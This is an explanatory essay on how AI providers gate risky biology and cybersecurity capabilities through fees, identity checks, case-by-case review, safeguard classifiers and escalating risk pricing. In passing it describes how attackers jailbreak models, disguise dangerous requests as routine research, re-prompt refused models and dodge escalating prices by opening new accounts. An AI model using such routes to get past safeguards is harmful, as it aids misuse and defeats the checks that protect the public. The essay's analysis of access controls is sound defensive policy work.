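# Fees, Identity Checks and Case-by-Case Approval as Ways to Control Access to Risky AI Capabilities

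## What is being restricted, and three ways to decide who gets in

Access control for AI means giving some users of a model abilities that other users do not get. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models on their own servers, and customers reach them through a website or a programming interface (an API), so the company can decide what a model will do for each account. Most abilities are available to anyone who signs up. A few, mainly in biology and computer security, could help a criminal or a hostile state as much as a scientist or an engineer. A provider can withhold these abilities from everyone, open them to everyone and accept the consequences, or put them behind a gate, which is a condition each user must meet before the provider unlocks the ability.

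### One ability, two uses

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that serves both legitimate work and serious harm. In biology, for example, scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another case, the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of work on the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model that can help with such research can also help someone who wants the dangerous material to cause harm.

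In hacking, the same request can serve legitimate or harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "Find vulnerabilities in my code". The person asking may be a programmer who plans to patch the flaws, or an intruder who has obtained someone else's code and falsely claims to own it.

Agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks themselves, are a less obvious case. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model converting a 50-million-line codebase in a day at the payments company Stripe, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. The ability to work unsupervised for hours through an unfamiliar system is useful for that job, and it is also much of what a network intrusion requires. Anthropic found the same class of model strong at linking the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance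 to moving between machines.

### Why the request is poor evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful. A phishing email, for example, may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. For most misuse, though, they expect a model that judges by text alone to block innocent requests and miss harmful ones.

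One of the essay's arguments is out of date. In 2024 it argued that instructions for making pathogens were already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that was not available anywhere else. The ambiguity remains, but it now has more serious consequences, and Anthropic expects capable adversaries to exploit it by presenting dangerous work as routine research.

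A provider that wants better evidence has to look beyond a single message. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest looking at the account, since a record of hundreds of queries reveals far more than any one of them. That record builds up only after the user has access, whereas a gate collects evidence about the person beforehand.

### Opening a capability to some accounts only

The usual tool for treating accounts differently is a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks or flags those in a restricted area. Anthropic starts with written rules about what counts as restricted biology, uses them to develop training data, trains the classifier on that data and tests whether people can trick it. When the classifier flags a message to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead.

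Since the classifier is separate from the main model, the provider can loosen it for individual accounts. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for a working attack on a published flaw in widely used web software. On a default account, GPT-5.5 refuses and may offer safer help, such as a scanner that checks for the vulnerable version. On an account that OpenAI has vetted, it writes the attack but refuses to test it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group under stronger checks, will run that test. OpenAI still blocks credential theft and malware deployment for vetted users.

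These levels differ mostly in what they permit. OpenAI trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more skilled. Anthropic's top two models in November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follow the same principle. They are one underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2.

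The drawback of a classifier is that the capability is still in the model, so anyone who gets round the classifier can use it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to make the capability removable, by adding a small module to a neural network for each sensitive subject. During training, texts on virology always changed the virology module but changed the network's shared core only about half the time, so most of what the network learned about virology ended up in the module. Switching the module off then removed most of that knowledge. In a model of 800 million parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, this worked nearly as well as training a separate model without the subject. The missing ability was also harder to restore than it is after methods that try to erase knowledge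 from a trained model. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, so for now providers mostly rely on classifiers.

### What the applicant must supply

Either technique leaves open who should get the looser settings. Gates differ in what they require of the applicant.

A fee gate admits anyone who pays. The provider may charge for entry, set a higher price for each use, or take a deposit that it returns unless it finds that the user misused the capability.

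An identity gate requires applicants to prove who they are and that they meet the provider's published criteria, such as working at a registered laboratory. Anyone who can prove both gets in.

A judgement gate requires a case that persuades a reviewer. The reviewer weighs each application, and may refuse someone who meets every listed criterion.

A second distinction, between fixed criteria and discretion, underlies these definitions. If the criteria are fixed, applicants can work out before applying whether they will get access, and two reviewers with the same file should reach the same result. Discretion lets reviewers use their own judgment, so the result may depend on who reviews the application.

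The kind of evidence requested does not always determine the type of gate, because an identity check can be part of either. In its *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, Anthropic verifies who applicants are, then weighs a range of factors, including whom an organisation ultimately works for, and may later narrow or withdraw the access it granted. If a reviewer can turn away somebody who has proved everything on the list, the identity check is part of a judgement gate, whatever the programme is called.

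A fee can also be set by a rule or at the provider's discretion. Anthropic posts a starting price for Mythos 5.2 of $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. A provider would be using discretion if it quoted each customer a private price and charged prohibitive prices to those it disliked. Mythos 5.2 is not an example of a fee gate, despite its posted price, because Anthropic sells access only to organisations it has already vetted.

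### Two ways to be wrong

Any gate can make two mistakes. A false approval lets in someone who will do harm. A false refusal shuts out someone who would not. (Engineers who work on classifiers speak of false negatives and false positives, but those are mistakes about messages. The terms here are for mistakes about people.)

Lowering one error tends to raise the other, and a little notation shows why. Suppose the provider boils down its evidence about each applicant to a score $s$, higher for more reassuring, and admits everyone who reaches a threshold $t$. Then

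- the false approval rate is $P(s \ge t \mid \text{would do harm})$;
- the false refusal rate is $P(s < t \mid \text{would do no harm})$.

Raising the threshold $t$ can only reduce the false approval rate and can only increase the false refusal rate. As long as some harmless applicants score lower than some harmful ones, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. At a fee gate, the score is the amount the applicant will pay, so the gate sorts well only if harmful users are poorer than harmless ones or less willing to spend.

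When few applicants intend harm, a check can turn away many harmless people for each dangerous one it stops. In an invented example, ten of 10,000 applicants intend harm. A check that stops nine of the ten and wrongly turns away 5% of the others lets in one dangerous person and refuses about 500 harmless ones. If a stricter check stops all ten but turns away 20% of the others, the provider refuses about 1,500 more harmless people to keep out one more dangerous person. That may be justified for a capability that could start an epidemic, but surely not for one that could deface a website.

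Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once, because it makes the scores of the two groups overlap less. The history of Fable 5's biology classifier is an example, though it involves messages rather than people. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Across all users, the safeguards for every subject combined fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a biologist would have triggered them constantly. In August 2026, after rewriting the rules and retraining, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model. It gave no rate for harmful requests that got through, but said the new classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content.

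Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked even then, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology. Better reading of the text had greatly reduced the problem, but whether to allow the remaining requests depended on who was asking. Anthropic offers those researchers vetted access.

### GPT-3 and structured access

Providers have faced this choice since 2020, when the worry was spam and disinformation. OpenAI (2020) released GPT-3, a model that continued any text a user gave it, through a private beta open only to "approved customers and use cases". OpenAI chose not to publish the model partly because it could adjust access through an API later but could not recall a published model. Developers had to pass a review before launching an application built on GPT-3. OpenAI asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and what the developer planned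 to do about misuse. It worried most about applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject.

That was a judgement gate, and it received far more applications than it could handle. By September, when OpenAI (2020) announced that it was licensing the technology to Microsoft, the API had drawn tens of thousands of applications. A separate programme for academic researchers also had tens of thousands of applicants, but it was starting with a very small number and giving priority to work on fairness and representation. A good applicant with another topic had to wait, which had much the same effect as a refusal while it lasted. In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list and credited better safeguards, such as a content filter and models that followed instructions more closely (OpenAI, 2021). It still reviewed products built on the API before they went live, so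 the gate now applied to products that would reach the public rather than to people who wanted to experiment.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes structured access as a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system, and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. A model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. The paper argues that a developer who shares only selected information about a dual-use tool cannot tell users enough for the good applications without also telling them enough for the bad ones. Its example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code, and then they could do everything.

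Keeping the model on a server lets people use it without getting the information behind it. The developer can then apply what Shevlane calls use controls, which cover who may use the system and for what, and add other controls that stop users from escaping these limits by modifying or reproducing the model. OpenAI used both rules and discretion to control the use of GPT-3. It treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam), and decided a third group, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

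Shevlane also addressed the objection that restricting access this way concentrates power in companies that have a commercial interest in the outcome and may not be accountable to anyone for their decisions. Shevlane's reply is that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for who gets access to what, whereas publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives nobody a say over what others do. The proposal is persuasive, but someone would still have to build such an institution, and OpenAI ran the GPT-3 review itself.

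### Open-weight models and the time a gate buys

Fees, identity checks and case-by-case approval work only if the developer keeps the model's parameters private. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, so no provider can restrict its use. Users can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Once an open-weight model is as capable as a restricted one, people who would have been refused access to the restricted model can use the open one instead.

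The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is best known for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February, and got as far on the networks as a leading closed model from the previous November. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused a task, the testers asked again a few times.

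Other measurements differ, though not by enough to change the picture:

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |

The October figure comes from *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions, so figures from public tests may understate the gap. The gap in biology is even less certain, because AISI warns against applying its result to other fields and an average over general abilities is a poor guide to virology.

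A gate on a closed model therefore mostly delays wider access to its abilities. AISI treats this delay as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare before similar abilities spread without safeguards. The delay can be short. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the delay only if they have access themselves, so each week a legitimate security team waits for approval leaves it one week less to prepare.

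## How AI companies decide access in late 2026

OpenAI began checking the identity of organisations that use its API in April 2025. In February 2026 it opened Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosens the safeguards on hacking for vetted users, and Anthropic followed in the spring with two security programmes. Both companies have since added tiers, and both now run programmes for biologists. Neither lists a fee for approval. Applicants mostly have to prove who they are for the lower tiers and persuade a reviewer for the higher ones. The US government takes part in the review for one Anthropic tier.

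### Daybreak Blue: an ID check and a security key

Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, a set of OpenAI security products. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), OpenAI launched Daybreak in May and added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August. Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware, responding to a break-in or checking that a patch works. Red is for advanced security tests, which can involve attacking a system with its owner's permission, and for controlled research into vulnerabilities.

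Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to get a paid plan first and then turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that requires two secure ways of signing in, at least one of them a physical security key. This key is a small device that stores a login credential and prevents it from being copied elsewhere, so a credential saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify as one. After these steps, the applicant can start the identity check. OpenAI rejects anyone the check shows to be under 18, and it does not offer Daybreak in every region.

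The security key stops a thief who has only a password from using an account that OpenAI has approved, but it does not show what the key's owner intends to do. It therefore belongs with the identity check, which would achieve little if somebody else could easily sign in afterwards. Existing users had to meet OpenAI's new security requirements by 1 October 2026 to keep their access, and anyone who later switches the setting off can lose approval and have to repeat the identity check.

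Applicants can tell in advance whether they meet the requirements described so far. The rest of the decision is harder to predict because OpenAI also weighs risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, none of which can be settled by proof of identity. Blue is therefore, strictly speaking, a judgement gate, though most of what an individual has to do is prove their identity and secure their account. Support staff can neither overturn a failed verification nor explain the checks behind it.

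Identity checks can also fail because of faults in the company's own system. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised, and asked their owners to apply again. It reviews those applications under the current requirements and does not promise to restore access.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. The organisation fills in an intake form, and Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the contact named on it to carry out a "know your business" check. This is the corporate version of know your customer (KYC), the checks that banks developed to establish who a customer is and whether their activity fits what is known about them. OpenAI then reviews the organisation's eligibility and suitability itself, and decides which tier it gets and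 which models and workspace or API account it may use.

After OpenAI approves an organisation, Daybreak stays off until an administrator there turns it on for chosen staff or a particular API project. In practice, OpenAI vets the employer and leaves much of the choice of individual users to the employer. A careless organisation could therefore give a dangerous employee access even if OpenAI judged the organisation correctly.

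### Daybreak Red and the newest models

Whether Blue is enough depends on the model as well as the work. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse fewer security requests with Blue approval, but OpenAI loosens the safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra only for users with Red access. Individuals cannot apply for Red, though a few have it as exceptions, so a freelance researcher who has passed every check open to them still gets the default refusals from those newer models.

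Red approval makes an organisation eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. The stronger GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval. The technical conditions also get stricter. OpenAI requires Red organisations to enforce single sign-on, which makes staff log in through one system the employer controls. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list.

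OpenAI bars both Blue and Red users from passing their access on to customers. Otherwise, an approved security firm could build a product on Daybreak and let thousands of people OpenAI had never checked use the model. OpenAI directs firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic sorts the three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program by the kind of work users may do. All three include the Mythos models, which differ from the public Fable models only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced this structure on 6 October. Until then, the programme offered one level of access, on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models.

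Defense Access covers much the same work as Daybreak Blue. Individuals can apply, including bug bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic asks them for a paid plan or an API account with billing set up, a physical government photo ID (not a photocopy), a description of their security work, and possibly a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. It also attests that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it must use phishing-resistant login methods and stop using long-lived keys.

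Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two days. That leaves little time to assess an applicant's character, so the decision probably rests mostly on the identity check and on whether the described work sounds like security work. Someone working alone can therefore use Mythos 5.2 for defensive tasks with a passport, a paid account and a credible description. OpenAI offers that person no equivalent access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

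Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with permission. They may be penetration testers, who break into clients' networks to find the weak points, or a company's own red team, which does the same from inside. Here the applicant has to prove competence as well as identity, and Anthropic lists different evidence for different applicants:

- A security firm needs one credential in its own name. It may be a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident-response teams), authority to assign entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, or recent credit for finding a flaw listed there.
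- A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year.
- A company's own red team needs proof of a wider security programme, such as a current audit certificate or a paid bug-bounty scheme that has run for a year. It also names the team's lead, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supplies certificates, published work or a redacted report.

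Much of this list would suit an identity gate. For example, a clerk can look up a firm's membership of FIRST in a public register, and any other clerk should get the same answer. Anthropic prefers evidence of that kind and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. But it tells applicants that matching a description on the list does not guarantee approval, which makes Red Team Access a judgement gate. Anthropic aims to complete reviews in two weeks, but in late 2026 they were taking longer because of demand.

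Specialized Access is for attacks on systems whose failure would endanger the public, such as flight software, power grids and interbank payment networks. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and detail what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running such a system is not enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and sets no target time. These conditions do not give applicants a checklist that guarantees approval.

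Limiting the number of users per organisation reduces the damage from any single false approval. An organisation can have up to 75 users with Red Team Access and up to 25 with Specialized Access, and everyone it adds must belong to the team named in the application. If it exceeds the limit in Anthropic's API console, all its workspaces there lose access until the number of users is back within the limit. Defense Access has no default limit for organisations. Anthropic also requires organisations in the two higher tiers to attest that they run background checks, so here too the employer does some of the vetting.

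Anthropic normally requires approved users in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Some activities stay forbidden in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline.

If an organisation applies for one of Anthropic's higher tiers and qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower tier while it considers the rest of the application. Anyone turned down can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

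An approved organisation may use the programme only on its own code, products and infrastructure until Anthropic approves work for others. Anthropic reviews each such service or product separately and aims to decide in about a week. A firm can get permission to run Claude itself and give clients a finished report, or to offer a defensive product in which customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

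### Project Glasswing: partners chosen by Anthropic

Before Mythos had a public application process of this kind, Anthropic chose which organisations received it. It started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners and has since expanded it to about 200. The first partners secured software that many others depend on. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the aim was to give them time to find and fix flaws before models of similar ability became generally available or reached attackers. Anthropic has continued to expand the project with the US government, focusing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and can meet strict security requirements.

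This is almost pure discretion. It suited April, when speed mattered and a few companies maintained much of the world's software. A provider can choose 50 well-known organisations without designing a form, and a major software company is very unlikely to be a front for criminals. The method is worse at finding competent but unknown teams, because the provider has to hear of them first.

OpenAI's early participants looked similar. In April, its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies and organisations that had signed up to support its security programmes. Eight were banks or asset managers, including JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock, and most of the others were technology or security firms such as Cisco and CrowdStrike. OpenAI also gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards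 and Innovation, to test the model's abilities and safeguards.

### Biology: institutions only, at OpenAI

None of OpenAI's biology programmes takes applications from people working alone. The broadest, Trusted Access for Biology Research, covers the company's general-purpose models. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants need a verifiable identity, proof that they belong to their organisation and may apply on its behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI can check identity and affiliation against records, but it has to judge whether the purpose fits the mission. That judgement should often be easy, as when a vaccine company wants help with vaccines.

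The contract then makes the institution responsible for its own people. The institution must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and most customers must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. An individual could hardly separate duties or provide an independent reporting channel, which partly explains why OpenAI deals only with institutions here.

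OpenAI has separate access rules for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology models. They launched in April 2026 for large customers in the United States, with Amgen and Moderna among the early users, and became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists what OpenAI looks for: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, proper oversight and safeguards against misuse, and a secure setting where only approved users can reach the model.

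OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an application process with several stages. An authorised representative of the organisation completes its verification and describes the research and the intended use. OpenAI then reviews the application and decides between two tiers. The Discovery tier supports everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, on an older model with stricter monitoring. The Research tier supports work at the frontier of biology and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. Finally, an owner or administrator accepts the terms, acknowledges the prices and authorises activation. An organisation in the Discovery tier needs another review to move up to the Research tier.

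Laboratories at US universities can apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which provides free seats but no API access and has its own eligibility and verification rules. The head of the laboratory or a designated lead submits the application. If the university already has an enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the request goes through that agreement instead. Approval of one laboratory does not extend to the rest of the university.

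OpenAI also has an older-style arrangement, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for institutions that already have a service agreement. They request an application from their account representative. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and their intended use, then gives approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects while still blocking help with weapons. An institution must therefore be a customer to apply, but that does not determine whether OpenAI approves the application.

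Anthropic's arrangements for biology are newer. In August 2026, while Fable 5 still passed dual-use biology requests to the weaker Opus 5, Anthropic committed to giving professional researchers trusted access to its models' strongest biology capabilities. Its Life Sciences Verification Program has two levels of authorisation, standard and high-risk. Approval for security work, even at the highest level, does not count towards either, because the Cyber Verification Program leaves the biology safeguards in place.

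### The tiers compared

The table sorts the main conditions into money, identity and judgement. Account security is under identity because it is meant to ensure that the provider or employer has approved the person using the account.

| Programme and tier | Open to | Money | Identity and security | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals | Paid plan | ID check, age 18 or over, security key | Intended use, risk, value to cybersecurity |
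| Daybreak Blue | Organisations | Business or enterprise account | Business check | Suitability review |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Business or enterprise account | Business check, single sign-on | Separate approval, and another for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Cyber Verification: Defense | Individuals and organisations | Paid plan or API billing | Photo ID; for organisations also registration details and secure logins | Description of the work; target two days |
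| Cyber Verification: Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Enterprise plan or API billing | As for Defense, plus background checks and company-controlled devices | Evidence of competence; target two weeks |
| Cyber Verification: Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Enterprise plan or API billing | As for Red Team, plus single sign-on and malware protection | In-depth review with the US government; no target |
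| Project Glasswing | Chosen organisations | No entry fee listed | Strict security controls | Importance of what the organisation protects |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Service agreement | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply | Fit between purpose and mission |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | Business or enterprise agreement, usage rates | Organisation check | Research, safeguards and public benefit |
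| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations | As for Discovery, with separate rates for the newest model | Organisation check | Additional review if moving up from Discovery |

Providers always use some judgement, but they rely on it more as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. An ID check confirms who an applicant is, and an accreditation shows that a firm tests systems for a living, but neither shows that an electricity company has agreed to let that firm attack its network next month. Somebody has to read documents and ask questions to find that out. This is slow and expensive, so providers reserve it for the smaller number of applicants who want the most hazardous permissions.

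The published criteria are therefore most informative where the stakes are lowest. A bug hunter can read Anthropic's rules for Defense Access and make a good guess at whether they will be approved. A firm that wants Specialized Access knows what it has to show but cannot tell how much evidence would be enough. Neither company's instructions to applicants include a refusal rate for any tier, so it is hard to say how often reviewers reject applicants who meet the listed conditions.

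### Where money comes in

Several tiers require payment, but paying does not guarantee approval in any of them. OpenAI tells prospective Daybreak customers that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access, and buying a subscription does not guarantee access to GPT-Rosalind either.

After approval, pricing works much as it does for other AI models. OpenAI began charging published rates for GPT-Rosalind on 5 October 2026. Approved users on Anthropic's Pro plan must buy usage credits to use Mythos models. Those on the larger Max and Ultra plans can use up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models combined, and can then pay for more. The same usage rules apply to Mythos and Fable models, so these charges ration computing power and do not single out the riskier version. Neither company takes a deposit that users would forfeit for misuse.

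OpenAI and Anthropic subsidise defenders they consider useful, whereas a fee gate would charge those defenders the same as everyone else. By April 2026 OpenAI had committed $10 million in API credits to security work, and the first recipients it named included Trail of Bits and Calif, two teams that research vulnerabilities. Through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI also invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to express interest, though doing so guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

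The closest thing to a fee gate is a service that gives customers a model's results without letting them prompt it directly. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use Claude Security to scan their own code with Mythos 5 at ordinary usage rates. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, and a person must approve each patch. They cannot ask Mythos to write an attack because they cannot send it their own requests. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest kind because it lets a malicious user try to steer the model towards harm. It has therefore opened these scans to paying Enterprise customers during a public beta, and it is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

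## The case for charging a fee or a deposit

If OpenAI or Anthropic controlled access with a fee, a self-taught researcher without an employer would get access on the same terms as a professor. Nobody would have to send in a passport or guess what a reviewer wants to read. The provider would need no reviewers and could open an account as soon as the payment cleared. That speed matters when restricting access gives defenders only a few months before open-weight models catch up.

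Fees also work when the customer is software. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes x402, a payment protocol launched in May 2025 that lets software, including AI agents, buy data and computing power on its own. An agent can pay a fee immediately, but an identity check requires finding the person behind the agent.

The economic argument for a fee is that it makes users bear some of the risk they create. If a use has probability $p$ of causing harm $h$, a fee of $ph$, the expected harm, leaves the use worthwhile only for people who gain more than that from it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but so rarely that the expected loss is about $100,000. In Shavell's view, anyone willing to pay about $100,000 should be able to run the plant, even if they could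 never pay for the worst accident.

A uniform fee matches the harm users cause only on average. Suppose one user in 1,000 would cause $1 million of harm and the rest would cause none. The expected harm is $1,000 per user, so the provider charges everyone $1,000. Honest users then pay for harm they would never cause, while the attacker pays only $1,000 for causing $1 million of harm. To make the attacker pay more, the provider has to charge more for riskier behaviour or take a deposit that only misusers forfeit.

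### Risk Tokens and a fivefold price

Dempsey's *Risk Tokens* (2025) proposes charging more for riskier requests. Dempsey, who works at the investment firm Compound, would have a classifier read each prompt and answer. A general question about how proteins fold would be charged at the normal rate. Questions about making toxins, or repeated attempts to get around the safeguards, would cost exponentially more. The idea comes partly from cryptocurrencies. Attacking the Bitcoin network is possible but prohibitively expensive, and the Solana network was repeatedly spammed when its transactions were too cheap.

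Dempsey's main target is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. He says finding one often takes 50 to 500 attempts, which together cost an attacker only a few dollars at ordinary prices. Under exponential pricing, the same attempts could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Heavy spending on risky requests would also stand out in the provider's accounts, so the pricing would help detect attackers as well as deter them. A more ambitious version would charge more when the model's internal activity passes through several dangerous subjects in a row. Dempsey reported that reading this activity took hours of human work per short prompt, so this version would need a method that takes far less labor.

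When a classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, charging more for it is better than blocking it. A vaccine researcher whose question looks suspicious pays a few cents more instead of getting no answer. But an attacker who makes a dangerous request look routine pays the normal rate, so pricing doesn't deter attackers the classifier misses. Dempsey also accepts that high prices could limit some research to rich institutions, and suggests allowances and grants for others.

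Price has a smaller role in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024). Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, suggested that a provider remove sensitive biology from its main model's training data and offer a second model, trained on that biology, at about five times the price. The higher price would give customers a reason to use the main model whenever it was good enough, and the extra money would pay for monitoring. The plan also includes passport checks, automated monitors, human audits of the most suspicious requests, and permanent bans. It depends on catching at least one of the many requests an attacker would need to make.

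The surcharge could help pay for expert audits. As a rough example, if a provider charges fifty cents for a request that normally costs ten and has experts audit 1% of requests, the surcharge raises $40 per audit, less the cost of the automated monitors. That might pay for a brief look by a biologist. The surcharge is a weak deterrent, because an attacker who needs 500 requests pays $250 instead of $50.

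Redwood would also let the price rise after signs of misuse. If the FBI had more than three investigations into attempted bioweapons open at once because of the model, the provider would have to shut down the service or make its monitoring much more reliable, for example by paying for more audits and raising the price to cover them.

### Why an escalating price needs costly accounts

Suppose a provider charges $0.02 for each flagged request and doubles the price after every 50. (The figures are invented, but they are on the scale Dempsey has in mind.) The first 50 requests cost $1, the next 50 cost $2, and so on. With a starting price $c$ that doubles every $m$ requests, the bill for $n$ requests, where $n$ is a multiple of $m$, is

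$$mc\,(2^{n/m}-1).$$

For 500 requests this is $1,023, against $10 at a flat $0.02. The last 50 alone cost $512.

The attacker can avoid nearly all of this by opening new accounts. Each one starts again at the lowest price, so ten accounts that send 50 requests each pay $10 in total. The escalating price works only if replacement accounts cost something too:

| Accounts used | Charges for 500 flagged requests | Total if each extra account costs $50 | Total if each extra account costs $1,000 |
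|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,023 | $1,023 | $1,023 |
| 2 | $62 | $112 | $1,062 |
| 5 | $15 | $215 | $4,015 |
| 10 | $10 | $460 | $9,010 |

At $50 an account, the attacker does best with two accounts and pays $112, roughly a ninth of the intended price. Opening a second account saves $961 in charges, so the attacker will stay with one account only if a second costs more than $961. An account that requires only a new email address costs almost nothing.

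The honest heavy user is in a worse position. A virologist who sends 1,000 flagged requests from a single account would owe $1,048,575. The provider could prevent this by returning the price to its starting level every month, but then an attacker with one account could send 50 requests a month for ten months and pay $10 in total. A cap on the price would help both the virologist and the attacker. An allowance for known researchers avoids that problem, but the provider has to know who they are.

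### Entry fees and names that cannot be replaced

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how much cooperation a community can sustain when anyone can shed a bad reputation by taking a new name, a problem AI providers now face. In their model, players meet at random and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. Everyone can see the history attached to a name. In each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

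When players can't change their names, they can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. But if new names are free, a player can cheat, collect the extra point and come back as an apparent newcomer. Established players can protect themselves by often cheating newcomers, who put up with it because good behaviour will earn them the same standing. This makes a fresh start unattractive, but honest newcomers suffer because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation.

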